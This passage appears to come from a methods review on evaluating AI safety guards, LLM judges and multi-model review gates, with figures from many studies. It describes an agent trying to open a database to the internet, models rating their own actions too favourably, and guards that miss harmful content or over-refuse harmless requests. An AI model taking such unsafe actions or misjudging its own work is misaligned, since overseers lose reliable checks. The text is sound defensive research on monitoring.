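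| Judge | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, three must agree | Abstentions, three must agree | Contradictions, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 8% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 1% | 38% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 1% | 65% | 28% |

Across all seven judges, contradiction rates were 3% to 47% without the gate and 0% to 2% with it, while abstention rates ranged from 5% to 65%. Some of the drop is automatic, because a gate that abstains cannot contradict itself. If the Qwen3.5 judge had abstained at random on 65% of calls in each evaluation, its contradictions would have fallen from 47% to about 6%. The gate reduced them to 1%, so it picked out the unstable cases.

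For the three most stable judges, a majority of three orders may be enough, with at most 5% contradictions and 1% abstentions. Sorting the evidence in a fixed way and asking the judge once takes less computation, and it also prevents the requester from choosing the order. But for 2% to 48% of the calls, depending on the judge, the decision from one fixed order differed from the decision most other orders gave, and the developer would have no warning.

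The study measures only consistency, because the 98 calls aren't labeled with correct decisions. A safety study would need those labels to report how many harmful calls still got through.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

He and Yu's system, Semantic Quorum Assurance, is a design for governing agents that manage cloud computers. One of their examples is an agent that tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall, so permission rules may not stop it. The design handles each proposed change in six steps:

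1. The agent submits the change with a record of what it observed and which tools it used.
2. Software scores the possible consequences. The score rises with the number of systems affected, the privileges needed, the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of undoing the change. Missing evidence raises it further.
3. A fixed procedure picks two, four or seven language models as reviewers, with more for riskier changes. It gives them different roles, such as security or backups, and limits the estimated error correlation between any two.
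4. Each reviewer reads the change in isolation and returns a digitally signed vote. It has no power to make the change itself.
5. The software approves the change if the votes in favour have enough weight and no reviewer in a critical role objects with high confidence.
6. A separate program repeats the selection of reviewers, checks the signatures and only then makes the change.

The rule in the fifth step is

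Σ w_i·c_i ≥ τ

where the sum covers the reviewers who approve, w_i is reviewer i's authority on the subject, c_i is its confidence after calibration, and the threshold τ rises with the consequence score. This is partly a vote and partly a gate. A change can pass despite an objection, but one confident objection from a critical role stops it.

If the final program and the keys are secure, the signatures prevent anyone from making a change without the required votes, reusing votes from an earlier change or substituting friendlier reviewers. This helps an auditor check that the procedure was followed, but as He and Yu acknowledge, it can't show that the reviewers were right.

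Their evidence on accuracy comes from a prototype and 500 scenarios that they generated from templates. They used 100 for calibration and tested on 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones, with five runs each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
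| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system did better than self-review on both measures, so its advantage didn't come only from rejecting more. The baselines are weak, though. In self-review, the agent that made a mistake has to find it, and Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate their own recent actions too favourably. The panel of copies used a compact model, while the full system could also use stronger ones. A single strong reviewer that had not proposed the change would have been a better test of whether a panel is necessary. An unweighted vote by the same reviewers would have shown what the weights and vetoes add.

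He and Yu removed some parts of the system one at a time. Unsafe approvals rose to 3.7% without vetoes and to 2.1% without confidence weights. The results on diversity are harder to interpret, because removing diversity altogether seemed to do less damage than removing one kind of it. A version labelled "no diversity" approved 6.9% of unsafe changes, but a version with one model family approved 21.0%, and one that gave every reviewer the same general role approved 14.8%. The "no diversity" label may refer only to dropping the diversity rule when picking reviewers.

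The test also excluded 30 ambiguous scenarios with incomplete evidence, where a disagreement gate should be most useful because the right action is to reject the change or ask for more information. The remaining test scenarios came from the same kinds of template as the calibration scenarios, so real changes could produce more errors. In a simulation, unsafe approvals by the full system rose from 0.1% with uncorrelated reviewers to 8.4% with fully correlated ones. The design is a reasonable way to record and enforce a review, but the 0.3% figure needs an outside test on real changes.

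### Controls for a disagreement gate

A study of a disagreement gate needs three controls, and two of them require no extra model calls:

- **A majority vote on the same outputs.** The vote uses the saved verdicts and decides every case. Comparing it with the gate shows how many errors the escalated cases contain and how many the gate leaves behind.
- **Random escalation at the same rate.** This is the counterpart of random abstention. If the gate escalates a share r of the cases, random escalation finds a share r of the errors on average. The seven-judge results look very different once this figure is next to them.
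- **The confidence of one model at equal coverage.** The researcher takes the score of a single checker and sets the threshold so that it escalates as many cases as the gate does. If this finds as many errors, the other checkers are unnecessary.

For the third control, the researcher should fix the gate's margin first and then adjust the single checker's confidence threshold to match, because a panel has only a few possible margins. Seven judges with yes-or-no verdicts, for example, can produce only margins of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The single checker should be the most accurate member of the panel, chosen on development data. None of the four studies of panels and gates above includes this comparison, so they can't show that disagreement is a better warning than one good model's own uncertainty.

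When a gate sends cases to a human reviewer, the study also has to count the reviewer's mistakes. In the example with joint failures, the reviewer would examine 1,421 cases and could correct at most 75 wrong majority votes. If the reviewer overturned more than 75 of the 1,346 correct ones, the system would be less accurate than the vote alone.

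## What shared conditions require

A paper that reports a higher score for check A than for check B often concludes that A's mechanism is better. That follows only if the mechanism is all that separates them. The conclusion therefore needs seven premises, and each can fail:

| A and B had the same... | One way this fails |
|---|---|
| task and policy text | A's prompt contains the shop's refund policy, and B's contains a general list of hazards. |
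| backbone | A runs on a newer model that would have improved B too. |
| information | A reads the order record, and B reads only the customer's message. |
| tuning effort | The researchers trained A on data like the test cases and ran B as downloaded. |
| budget | A makes ten model calls per case, and B makes one. |
| operating point | A blocks 20% of harmless requests and B blocks 2%, so A also catches more harmful ones. |
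| fallback after a block | A's agent learns what to fix and tries again, while B's run ends. |

Changing only the policy text can change a guard's score substantially. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on conversations with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. Replacing each guard's own policy with one written for companions raised the F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B from 0.48 to 0.59 but lowered that of Qwen3Guard 8B from 0.56 to 0.44. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input, while Qwen3Guard has a fixed template.

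When a study scores finished tasks, the fallback after a block affects the results. Suppose checks A and B give identical verdicts and wrongly block the same 40 refunds. A person reviews A's blocks and approves 38 of the refunds, while B's customers get a refusal. The system with A therefore completes 38 more tasks. A study should give both checks the same fallback or report their verdicts separately from the task outcomes.

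### One guard, with and without reasoning

A study can hold everything else fixed and still rank two methods the wrong way round if it ignores the operating point. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's training set, about 127,000 examples that include written reasoning. They then ran the guard in two modes. In one, it reasoned before giving its verdict. In the other, the software supplied the opening of the answer, so the next token had to be the verdict. The score in both modes was the probability of "unsafe" at that position. Averaged over nine safety test sets, weighted by size, the results were:

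| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| ROC AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning raised the guard's accuracy by almost four points, but at a 1% false positive rate the guard caught nearly three times as many harmful texts without reasoning as with it. With reasoning, it caught no harmful texts at that rate on two of the nine test sets.

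At its default threshold, the reasoning mode had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false positive rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, it would catch 154 harmful requests and block about 1,500 harmless ones. If the developer allowed only 98 harmless requests to be blocked, the model would catch 28 harmful requests with reasoning and 80 without it.

Even the accuracy gain from reasoning may come partly from the threshold. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the guard ranked texts better without reasoning (a ROC AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.921 with reasoning) but classified only 67% correctly, compared with 81% with reasoning. A threshold of 0.5 was probably a poor fit for the mode without reasoning, and a threshold chosen on other data might have closed much of the accuracy gap.

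Chegini and colleagues also tested eight general models as safety classifiers without fine-tuning. With reasoning, all eight had lower average recall at a 1% false positive rate, by 2 to 24 points, but six had higher accuracy.

In a second task, models checked whether an answer was faithful to a source document, and whether reasoning helped depended on the false positive rate. At a 1% rate, Lynx 8B, a model trained for this task, caught 46.5% of unfaithful answers without reasoning and 35.4% with it. At 15%, it caught 71.6% without reasoning and 77.9% with it. On questions about COVID-19, however, the reasoning model QwQ 32B did better with reasoning even at the 1% rate, catching 70.6% compared with 26.6% without it. It made very few false alarms on that test set to begin with.

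### How reasoning removes usable thresholds

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss of recall to the scores. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each verdict. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over all the false positives also rose steadily. A likely reason is that once the model has written that a text is dangerous, it is almost certain to answer "unsafe", whether or not its reasoning was sound.

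When most of a guard's scores lie close to 0 or 1, its mistakes look as certain as its correct verdicts. Suppose a guard gives the same top score to 770 of 1,000 harmful texts and 150 of 1,000 harmless ones. A threshold at that score blocks all 920 texts, and a higher one blocks nothing. No threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%, even though recall at the default setting looks good.

GuardReasoner-VL 3B, a guard that reads images as well as text, is an extreme case of this. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and that it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

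Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the strict false positive rate, but the mode without reasoning still did better overall. Averaging the scores of the two modes raised recall on the COVID-19 questions to 79.2%. But Qwen2.5 32B's average recall across the safety tests was 33.0% with the combined score and 36.1% without reasoning. Combining the scores also requires running both modes. A study that proposes a reasoning guard should therefore compare it with the same guard without reasoning, at the false positive rate the product needs.

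### Setting thresholds on separate data

To compare checks at the same operating point, a researcher can set the thresholds as follows:

1. Choose a target false positive rate α that suits the intended use, before seeing any results.
2. Collect n harmless calibration cases that resemble the intended traffic. Keep them separate from the training, development and test data.
3. Run every check on these cases and record the scores.
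4. For each check, find the lowest threshold at which it blocks no more than α·n of the cases.
5. Fix the thresholds, run the checks on the test data, and count recall and the false positive rate there.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a target false positive rate of 1%, each check may block ten. Because so few cases determine the threshold, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.8%. *Reasoning's Razor* uses each test set's own labels to find the threshold for its recall figures, so they show how well each mode can separate the cases. A threshold fixed in advance would probably miss the 1% target somewhat.

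The fifth step is necessary because a threshold may not carry over to new data. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined a check that flags an email agent's reply if it resembles the retrieved text too closely. Xiao set the threshold to allow at most 3 alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies, and it produced none. When the request templates and source record formats were new, the check flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies by one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 by another (35.9%). If two checks have different false positive rates on the test data, the study has to report this and should not present their recall figures as matched.

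Researchers should also count blocked cases directly. The public software for this check estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds, which gave a false positive rate of 50.0% for one version of the check. Xiao counted only 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless cases for that version, or 1.5%.

If a hosted service returns no score, the researcher can adjust the other checks to match its false positive rate. For example, if the service blocks 3% of the harmless calibration cases, the target for the other checks is also 3%. If the service offers several sensitivity settings, each gives another rate to match. When neither of two checks has an adjustable threshold, one is clearly better only if it has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate. Otherwise the ranking depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

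Asking a language model to state its confidence also produces a coarse score. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ 32B for a number from 0 to 100 with each verdict and compared it with the token probabilities in the same replies. Without reasoning, at a 1% false positive rate, average recall was 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with the probabilities. On several test sets, recall with the stated numbers was zero, probably because the model used only a few values and gave the highest one to too many harmless texts. Stated confidence can still be worth trying when a judge provides no other score, as long as the study reports how many distinct values the judge used.

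### Equal tuning effort

Machine learning has a long history of gains that disappear when researchers tune the baselines equally. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic search to tune older and newer network designs, and found that a well-tuned standard design outperformed more recent ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) compared variants of a method for generating images and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. These systems predate today's guard models, so the studies are a reason for caution rather than evidence about any particular guard.

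A single setting can cause the same problem. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that reasons through the model's internal states instead of writing out its reasoning. The 8B version had the highest mean F1 in the main comparison, 0.849 over three tasks (judging requests, judging responses and detecting refusals), followed by Qwen3Guard 4B with 0.845. The comparison counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe for both requests and responses. Counting it as safe for requests but unsafe for responses would raise Qwen3Guard's mean to 0.853, slightly above RealGuard's.

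This calculation slightly favours Qwen3Guard because it uses the test results to choose the setting, whereas a fair study would use development data. Still, a lead of 0.004 means little if changing one yes-or-no setting can reverse it.

It is better to give each method the same number of tuning trials on the same development data, and report how many each one received, than to give every method identical settings. Two methods may need different learning rates, prompt formats or temperatures, so settings copied from the proposed method can make a baseline perform worse than it could. A trial could be a new version of the prompt for a judge, or a revision of the rules for a validator.

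### A trained guard against untrained ones

*CompanionSafe* shows the most common form of the tuning problem, in which researchers train a guard on their own data and compare it with models that were not trained on any of it. Liao and colleagues had a language model play users who probed companion chatbots for one harmful behaviour per conversation, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the behaviour occurred. If it did, the researchers cut the conversation right after the first harmful reply to make an unsafe example and, where possible, just before that reply to make a safe one.

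Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 16,846 of these examples and called the result CompanionGuard. They tested it on 857 more, of which 528 were unsafe. The other checks received the companion policy but no training. The recall and false positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1:

| Check | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.786 | 94% | 73% |
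| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.783 | 82% | 44% |
| CompanionGuard | 0.775 | 74% | 27% |
| Blocking everything | 0.762 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 71% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.585 | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.264 | 16% | 3% |

The checks' false positive rates range from 3% to 73%, so their F1 scores are a poor guide to which check is best. CompanionGuard missed fewer unsafe replies than Gemini and flagged fewer safe ones. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more unsafe replies than CompanionGuard but also flagged more safe ones, and it is not known how many unsafe replies they would catch at CompanionGuard's false positive rate of 27%.

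CompanionGuard's largest lead is in naming the type of harm. Its macro-F1, the average F1 over 13 kinds of harm and "safe", was 0.683, compared with 0.572 for the best judge. Training helps here partly because it teaches a guard how this dataset divides overlapping categories such as control and manipulation, while a judge is given only the definitions.

The labels also rest on information that the tested checks lacked. When Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the data, it knew which behaviour each conversation was meant to test. As a baseline, it had only the general policy, and it agreed with its own labels just 72% of the time. Because the labelling looked for one behaviour, a "safe" example may contain a different kind of harm, so some of the judges' false positives could be correct. (Using one model as both labeller and baseline is also a problem of independent scoring.)

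The study does show that a company with thousands of labelled examples from its own product can greatly improve a guard's performance on similar data. Training raised Llama Guard 3's F1 from 0.264 to 0.775. Liao and colleagues also trained two other 8B models on the same examples, and these reached 0.753 and 0.699. The lower score was Qwen3Guard's, although it had outperformed Llama Guard 3 before training. A guard's performance as downloaded is therefore a poor guide to its performance after training.

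This comparison cannot show that guard models suit the task better than judges. To show that, researchers would have to refine the judges' prompts on the training data, perhaps adding labelled examples, and compare every check at the same false positive rate. The comparison with untrained models also doesn't show that cutting conversations at the first harmful reply makes better training data. Liao and colleagues tested this separately, against the same number of examples from whole conversations. Their method reduced the false positive rate from 45.9% to 27.1%, but the published figures imply that recall also fell, from about 80% to 74%, so part of the difference may come from a change of threshold.

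Tests on other data also help show whether a guard's training carries over. On two collections of real companion conversations, CompanionGuard's F1 was 0.42 and 0.59, compared with 0.27 and 0.30 for Llama Guard 3 with the same policy, so some of the training carried over. But blocking everything would score higher, at 0.46 and 0.88, and these tests did not include the judges.

### Calls, tokens, latency, memory and money

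Researchers measure cost in several ways, and two methods that match on one measure can be far apart on another.

- Calls are the number of times a model runs. They are easy to count, but one call may generate a single token and another a thousand.
- Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes. Studies should count the two separately, because writing usually takes longer per token.
- Latency is the delay before a verdict. It depends on the hardware, the software and how many cases run together.
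- Memory determines which machines can run a check. At two bytes per parameter, an 8B guard needs about 16 GB for its parameters alone.
- Money depends on prices, which change, so a study should publish the token counts or running times behind any figure.

Debate and nine-sample voting, for example, can use the same number of calls while debate processes more than three times as many tokens.

Na measured two guards on the same graphics processor. GuardReasoner-VL 3B generated about 238 tokens before each verdict and took 10.12 seconds. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard 2B, generated none and took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times faster. If the processor cost a dollar an hour and handled one case at a time, 10,000 verdicts would cost about $28 with GuardReasoner-VL and 19 cents with ResponseGuard. An image adds 88 milliseconds to ResponseGuard's time, which reduces its speed advantage to about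 65 times.

The two guards were close in accuracy. On responses, ResponseGuard had an F1 of 0.773 and the other guard had 0.766. On requests, the scores were 0.759 and 0.787. The guards have different backbones, and the reasoning guard's accuracy figures match those its developers published, so this compares two finished guards. The difference in time is large enough to matter whatever its exact size, but the 0.007 difference in F1 on responses is not good evidence for either design.

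Latency figures from separate papers do not belong in the same table. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner 3B, the text-only relative of Na's reasoning baseline, generated about 267 tokens and took 0.62 seconds per case, roughly a sixteenth of the time in Na's test. Some of the gap may come from Liu and colleagues running eight cases at once, and some from differences in models, hardware and software.

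Their measurements also show why token counts are a poor substitute for time. RealGuard 8B used an average of 1.6 reasoning steps, 167 times fewer than the 269 reasoning tokens GuardReasoner 8B wrote. But its latency was only 14 times lower, at 57 milliseconds compared with 792, because both guards still have to read the input and write the verdict. Model size is also a poor substitute for time. Qwen3Guard 0.6B took 33 milliseconds and Llama Guard 3 8B took 29, probably because Qwen3Guard wrote about 12 tokens per verdict and Llama Guard about 3.

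Some delays occur only occasionally. RealGuard can use a second model to explain a verdict, which takes another 245 milliseconds for the 8B version. A service that explains a verdict only when it blocks something would rarely add this delay. A study should report the time for a routine check and the time for an explanation separately.

A check can also use a lot of computation without causing a noticeable delay. ResponseGuard is fast enough to run after every sentence as the model writes. For a 20-sentence response, this takes 20 calls and about 1.4 seconds of computation, but each check finishes before the model has written the next sentence. In Na's test, this stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they were complete. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, since every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. A study that compares this method with a baseline that reads each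 response once should hold both to the same limit on the share of harmless responses stopped, not just the same error rate per call.

A researcher should match the safety checks on the measure that limits the intended use. For a live chat, this is usually latency. For a guard on a phone, it may be memory, and for an overnight review of stored conversations, it is more likely to be money.

### Methods built for other conditions

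Developers of a method can object that equal conditions handicap it. GuardReasoner performs poorly with a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, and Qwen3Guard lost accuracy with a policy it was not built to read. Voting needs several calls to work. If a study imposes one prompt and one budget on every method, it will favour whichever method those conditions suit.

The objection holds for comparisons of finished products but not for comparisons of mechanisms, so a study should report two comparisons.

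A controlled comparison changes only the mechanism being tested. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner's training set. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict, with everything else the same. Averaged over three runs, F1 was 0.8135 with reasoning and 0.8142 without it. With T5-base, a smaller and older model, F1 was 0.730 with reasoning and 0.800 without it.

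These results come from small models trained for one pass through the data. The released GuardReasoner 1B, which had a longer training process, reached 0.821. Na also used the same learning rate for both versions, and a different rate might have suited the reasoning version better.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test that supports Na's result. They continued training GuardReasoner in three sizes, either with written reasoning or with verdicts alone:

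| Size | Original | Trained further with written reasoning | Trained further on verdicts alone | RealGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| 3B | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| 8B | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.850 |

Written reasoning made a difference of less than 0.01 at every size, and the direction varied. RealGuard did better than both controls, so more training alone does not explain its gain over GuardReasoner. But each figure is from one run, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

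*Reasoning's Razor* seems to conflict with this because accuracy in that study was almost four points higher with reasoning. The training may explain the difference. Chegini and colleagues trained their guard on examples with reasoning and then switched the reasoning off, while Na trained a separate version to work without it. A method with one part removed can perform worse than a method designed without that part. In a controlled comparison, researchers should therefore retrain the baseline after removing a part, where possible.

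The other comparison runs each method at its best within a stated budget. Every method can have its own backbone, prompt and settings, but all of them have to meet the same limits. The latencies that Liu and colleagues published allow a comparison of this kind. The table gives the best mean F1 over the three tasks at four limits, and then the best result for Qwen3Guard if the treatment of "controversial" texts can differ between requests and responses:

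| Latency limit | Best guard as published | Qwen3Guard with adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | RealGuard 1B, 0.829 | none is fast enough |
| 40 ms | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 0.830 | 0.6B, 0.834 |
| 50 ms | RealGuard 3B, 0.843 | 0.6B, 0.834 |
| 100 ms | RealGuard 8B, 0.849 | 4B, 0.853 |

The best choice depends on the limit and on one setting. The table omits the false positive rate. A complete version would also limit that rate and rank the guards by recall, just as a comparison of abstention methods can hold coverage equal.

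The two comparisons can favor different methods. If a method wins only when every method has its own best setup, its advantage may come from a stronger backbone or more tuning, either of which could also be used with the baselines. If it wins only under controlled conditions, its mechanism may be worth developing, but a buyer has no reason to choose it yet.

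## Test cases, reference labels and statistical uncertainty

A comparison under equal conditions is still unfair if the test cases or their labels favour one check, and inconclusive if there are too few cases to tell two checks apart.

### What the test set should contain

A test set for a safety check needs four kinds of case:

| Cases | Example | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | a customer asks where a parcel is | false alarms in everyday use |
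| Harmless requests that look dangerous | a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process | false alarms caused by wording |
| Clear harms | someone asks for help breaking into a stranger's email account | recall |
| Borderline cases | someone asks how lockpicking works | how strictly the check applies the policy |

(The Python example comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026).)

Researchers should report false positive rates separately for ordinary requests and for harmless requests that look dangerous, because a combined rate depends on the proportion of each in the test set. For example, if a check wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary requests and 20% of harmless requests that look dangerous, its combined false positive rate is about 2.5% when a tenth of the harmless test cases look dangerous and about 10% when half of them do.

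The test set also needs all four kinds in every language the product serves. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), WildGuard had an F1 of 0.94 on the English prompts of one multilingual dataset but 0.17 on the Arabic ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, in its stricter setting, scored 0.92 in English and 0.88 in Arabic, so a test in English alone would have put WildGuard slightly ahead.

Translating English cases is an inexpensive way to start, but it can miss harms specific to a country or community. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, which native speakers scored. The project then turned the failures they found into policies for guards. Guards gave different scores for the same policy in English and in Farsi, so a study has to state the language of both the policy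 and the cases.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The benchmarks below were built to test language models, but researchers can use the same prompts to measure a guard's false positives.

- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts.
- OR-Bench has more than 80,000 synthetic harmless prompts in ten categories, and a much smaller set of harmful ones.
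- OverBench has 450,000 prompts. Its developers generated a separate set for each of several models, to find harmless prompts which that model refuses.

A study that draws its prompts from a harmless-only set, such as OverBench, also needs harmful cases, because a check that allows everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A model's over-refusal rate also poorly predicts how well it resists harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The correlation between this rate and how often a model complied with harmful requests was −0.03. Harmful compliance varied much less between models, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

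Over-refusal benchmarks overstate how many false alarms ordinary users would see, because their developers chose prompts likely to cause them. A benchmark generated against one model can also make that model look worse than its competitors. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), which introduced OverBench, acknowledges that it doesn't analyse justified refusals.

If a study tests a complete system, it should label refusal and harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this on XSTest, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help.

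### Labels written for another policy

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the policy behind the label. Qwen3Guard shows how much this matters, since its "controversial" label can count as safe or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores from its technical report for two datasets, and the average over all seven English prompt datasets in the report:

| Guard and setting | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation set | Average of seven |
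|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, controversial counts as unsafe | 0.914 | 0.688 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, controversial counts as safe | 0.760 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better setting for each dataset | 0.914 | 0.813 | 0.900 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.903 | 0.741 | 0.870 |

Aegis has a strict policy and OpenAI's dataset has a more permissive one, so the Qwen3Guard setting that raises the score on one lowers it on the other. The report's headline average of 0.900 for Qwen3Guard uses whichever setting scored higher on each dataset. With either setting fixed, Qwen3Guard's average is slightly below PolyGuard's. Researchers can fairly choose a setting based on a dataset's written policy, but not based on its test scores.

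A guard without such a setting can't adapt. The Qwen team also tested guards on its own Chinese dataset about politically sensitive topics, one of the categories in Qwen3Guard's policy. Qwen3Guard 8B scored up to 0.89 on the prompts, while WildGuard scored 0.18. WildGuard scored 0.82 on a Chinese translation of its own test set, so language alone can't explain the low score. The likely cause is the difference between the two guards' policies.

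The technical report found more disagreement between policies on prompts than on responses. It suggests this may be because some datasets allow doubtful prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others block them in advance.

To prevent labels from deciding the ranking, researchers can map the categories before testing:

1. Write down the policy that the study is meant to enforce.
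2. For each category in the test data, record whether that policy and each guard's documentation cover it, exclude it or leave it unclear.
3. Compare the guards on the categories that all of them cover.
4. Report the remaining categories separately.
5. Have at least two people label disputed cases under the study's policy, without seeing any check's verdict. Keep the cases they can't settle in a separate group.

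Suppose a dataset has 200 cases labelled harmful, of which 120 are requests for dangerous help and 80 are only profane. Guard A's policy doesn't cover profanity, but guard B's does.

| | Dangerous help (120) | Profanity (80) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 108 caught (90%) | 8 caught (10%) | 58% |
| Guard B | 96 caught (80%) | 68 caught (85%) | 82% |

B is far ahead on the total, although A is better at the task they share. A's misses matter to a company that needs to block profanity, but they don't show that A is worse at detecting dangerous requests.

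Researchers can also relabel the data or change the guard's policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled existing datasets in two phases, with people resolving disputes. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose operators can add, narrow or redefine categories at run time. *UniGuard* (2026) describes two benchmarks, DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench, in which every case comes with its own policy. These benchmarks suit guards that take a policy as input, but a guard with built-in categories would lose points for not applying rules it never received.

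### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. All nine guards for which the paper gives both figures were less accurate on the new prompts:

| Guard | All prompts | Public | New | Fall in points | Fall expected from the mix alone |
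|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 46 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 38 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 66.2% | 27.6% | 39 | 16 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 41 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% | 10 | 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 7 | 5 |
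| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 28 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 | 24 |
| Blocking everything | 64.7% | 61.5% | 93.1% | −32 | −32 |

The tenth guard, a community version of the first Llama Guard, scored 38.0% overall. A baseline that blocks everything would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards.

The last column shows a problem with comparing accuracy on the two sets. The published totals imply that 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. (The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445, so these shares are approximate.) Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. If both rates stayed the same, its accuracy would still drop by about 24 points on the new set, and the actual drop was 26. For Qwen3Guard, the different share of harmless prompts explains only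 about 3 points of the 57-point drop. Chance can't explain the rest either, since Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at about 8 points.

Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalize, not by overall accuracy. But a guard can have a small gap between its scores on the two sets because it does poorly on both. A guard that flips a coin would score about 50% on each and have the smallest gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young considers the best at generalizing, is not far from that. Recall and the false positive rate on new prompts would be better measures.

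### Is training-data overlap the cause?

One explanation for the fall is that the guards had already seen the public prompts, or close copies of them, in training. This is plausible because developers often train guards on the same collections that researchers use for testing. *GSPR* (2025), for example, trains a guard on samples from Aegis, WildGuard's data and OR-Bench. Aegis contains prompts from earlier collections of attacks, so a test prompt can get into the training data indirectly. Even if the test prompts differ from the training prompts, a guard may have learned a collection's style.

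Young acknowledges that the study can't prove overlap. The new prompts may be harder, or differ in style from the guards' training data. The new prompts' labels are also debatable. The paper's examples of new prompts that a guard should stop include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a request for a late refund after a death in the family. Many policies would allow both. The annotators agreed closely (κ of 0.89), but that doesn't show the guards' developers would have chosen the same labels.

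Setup faults could also have lowered some scores. Nemotron did well in the guard comparisons described earlier but caught 45% of the harmful prompts in this study, and 13% to 21% of its outputs in one experiment contained no readable verdict. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores. It lists wrongly configured prompt templates among the faults this check can reveal.

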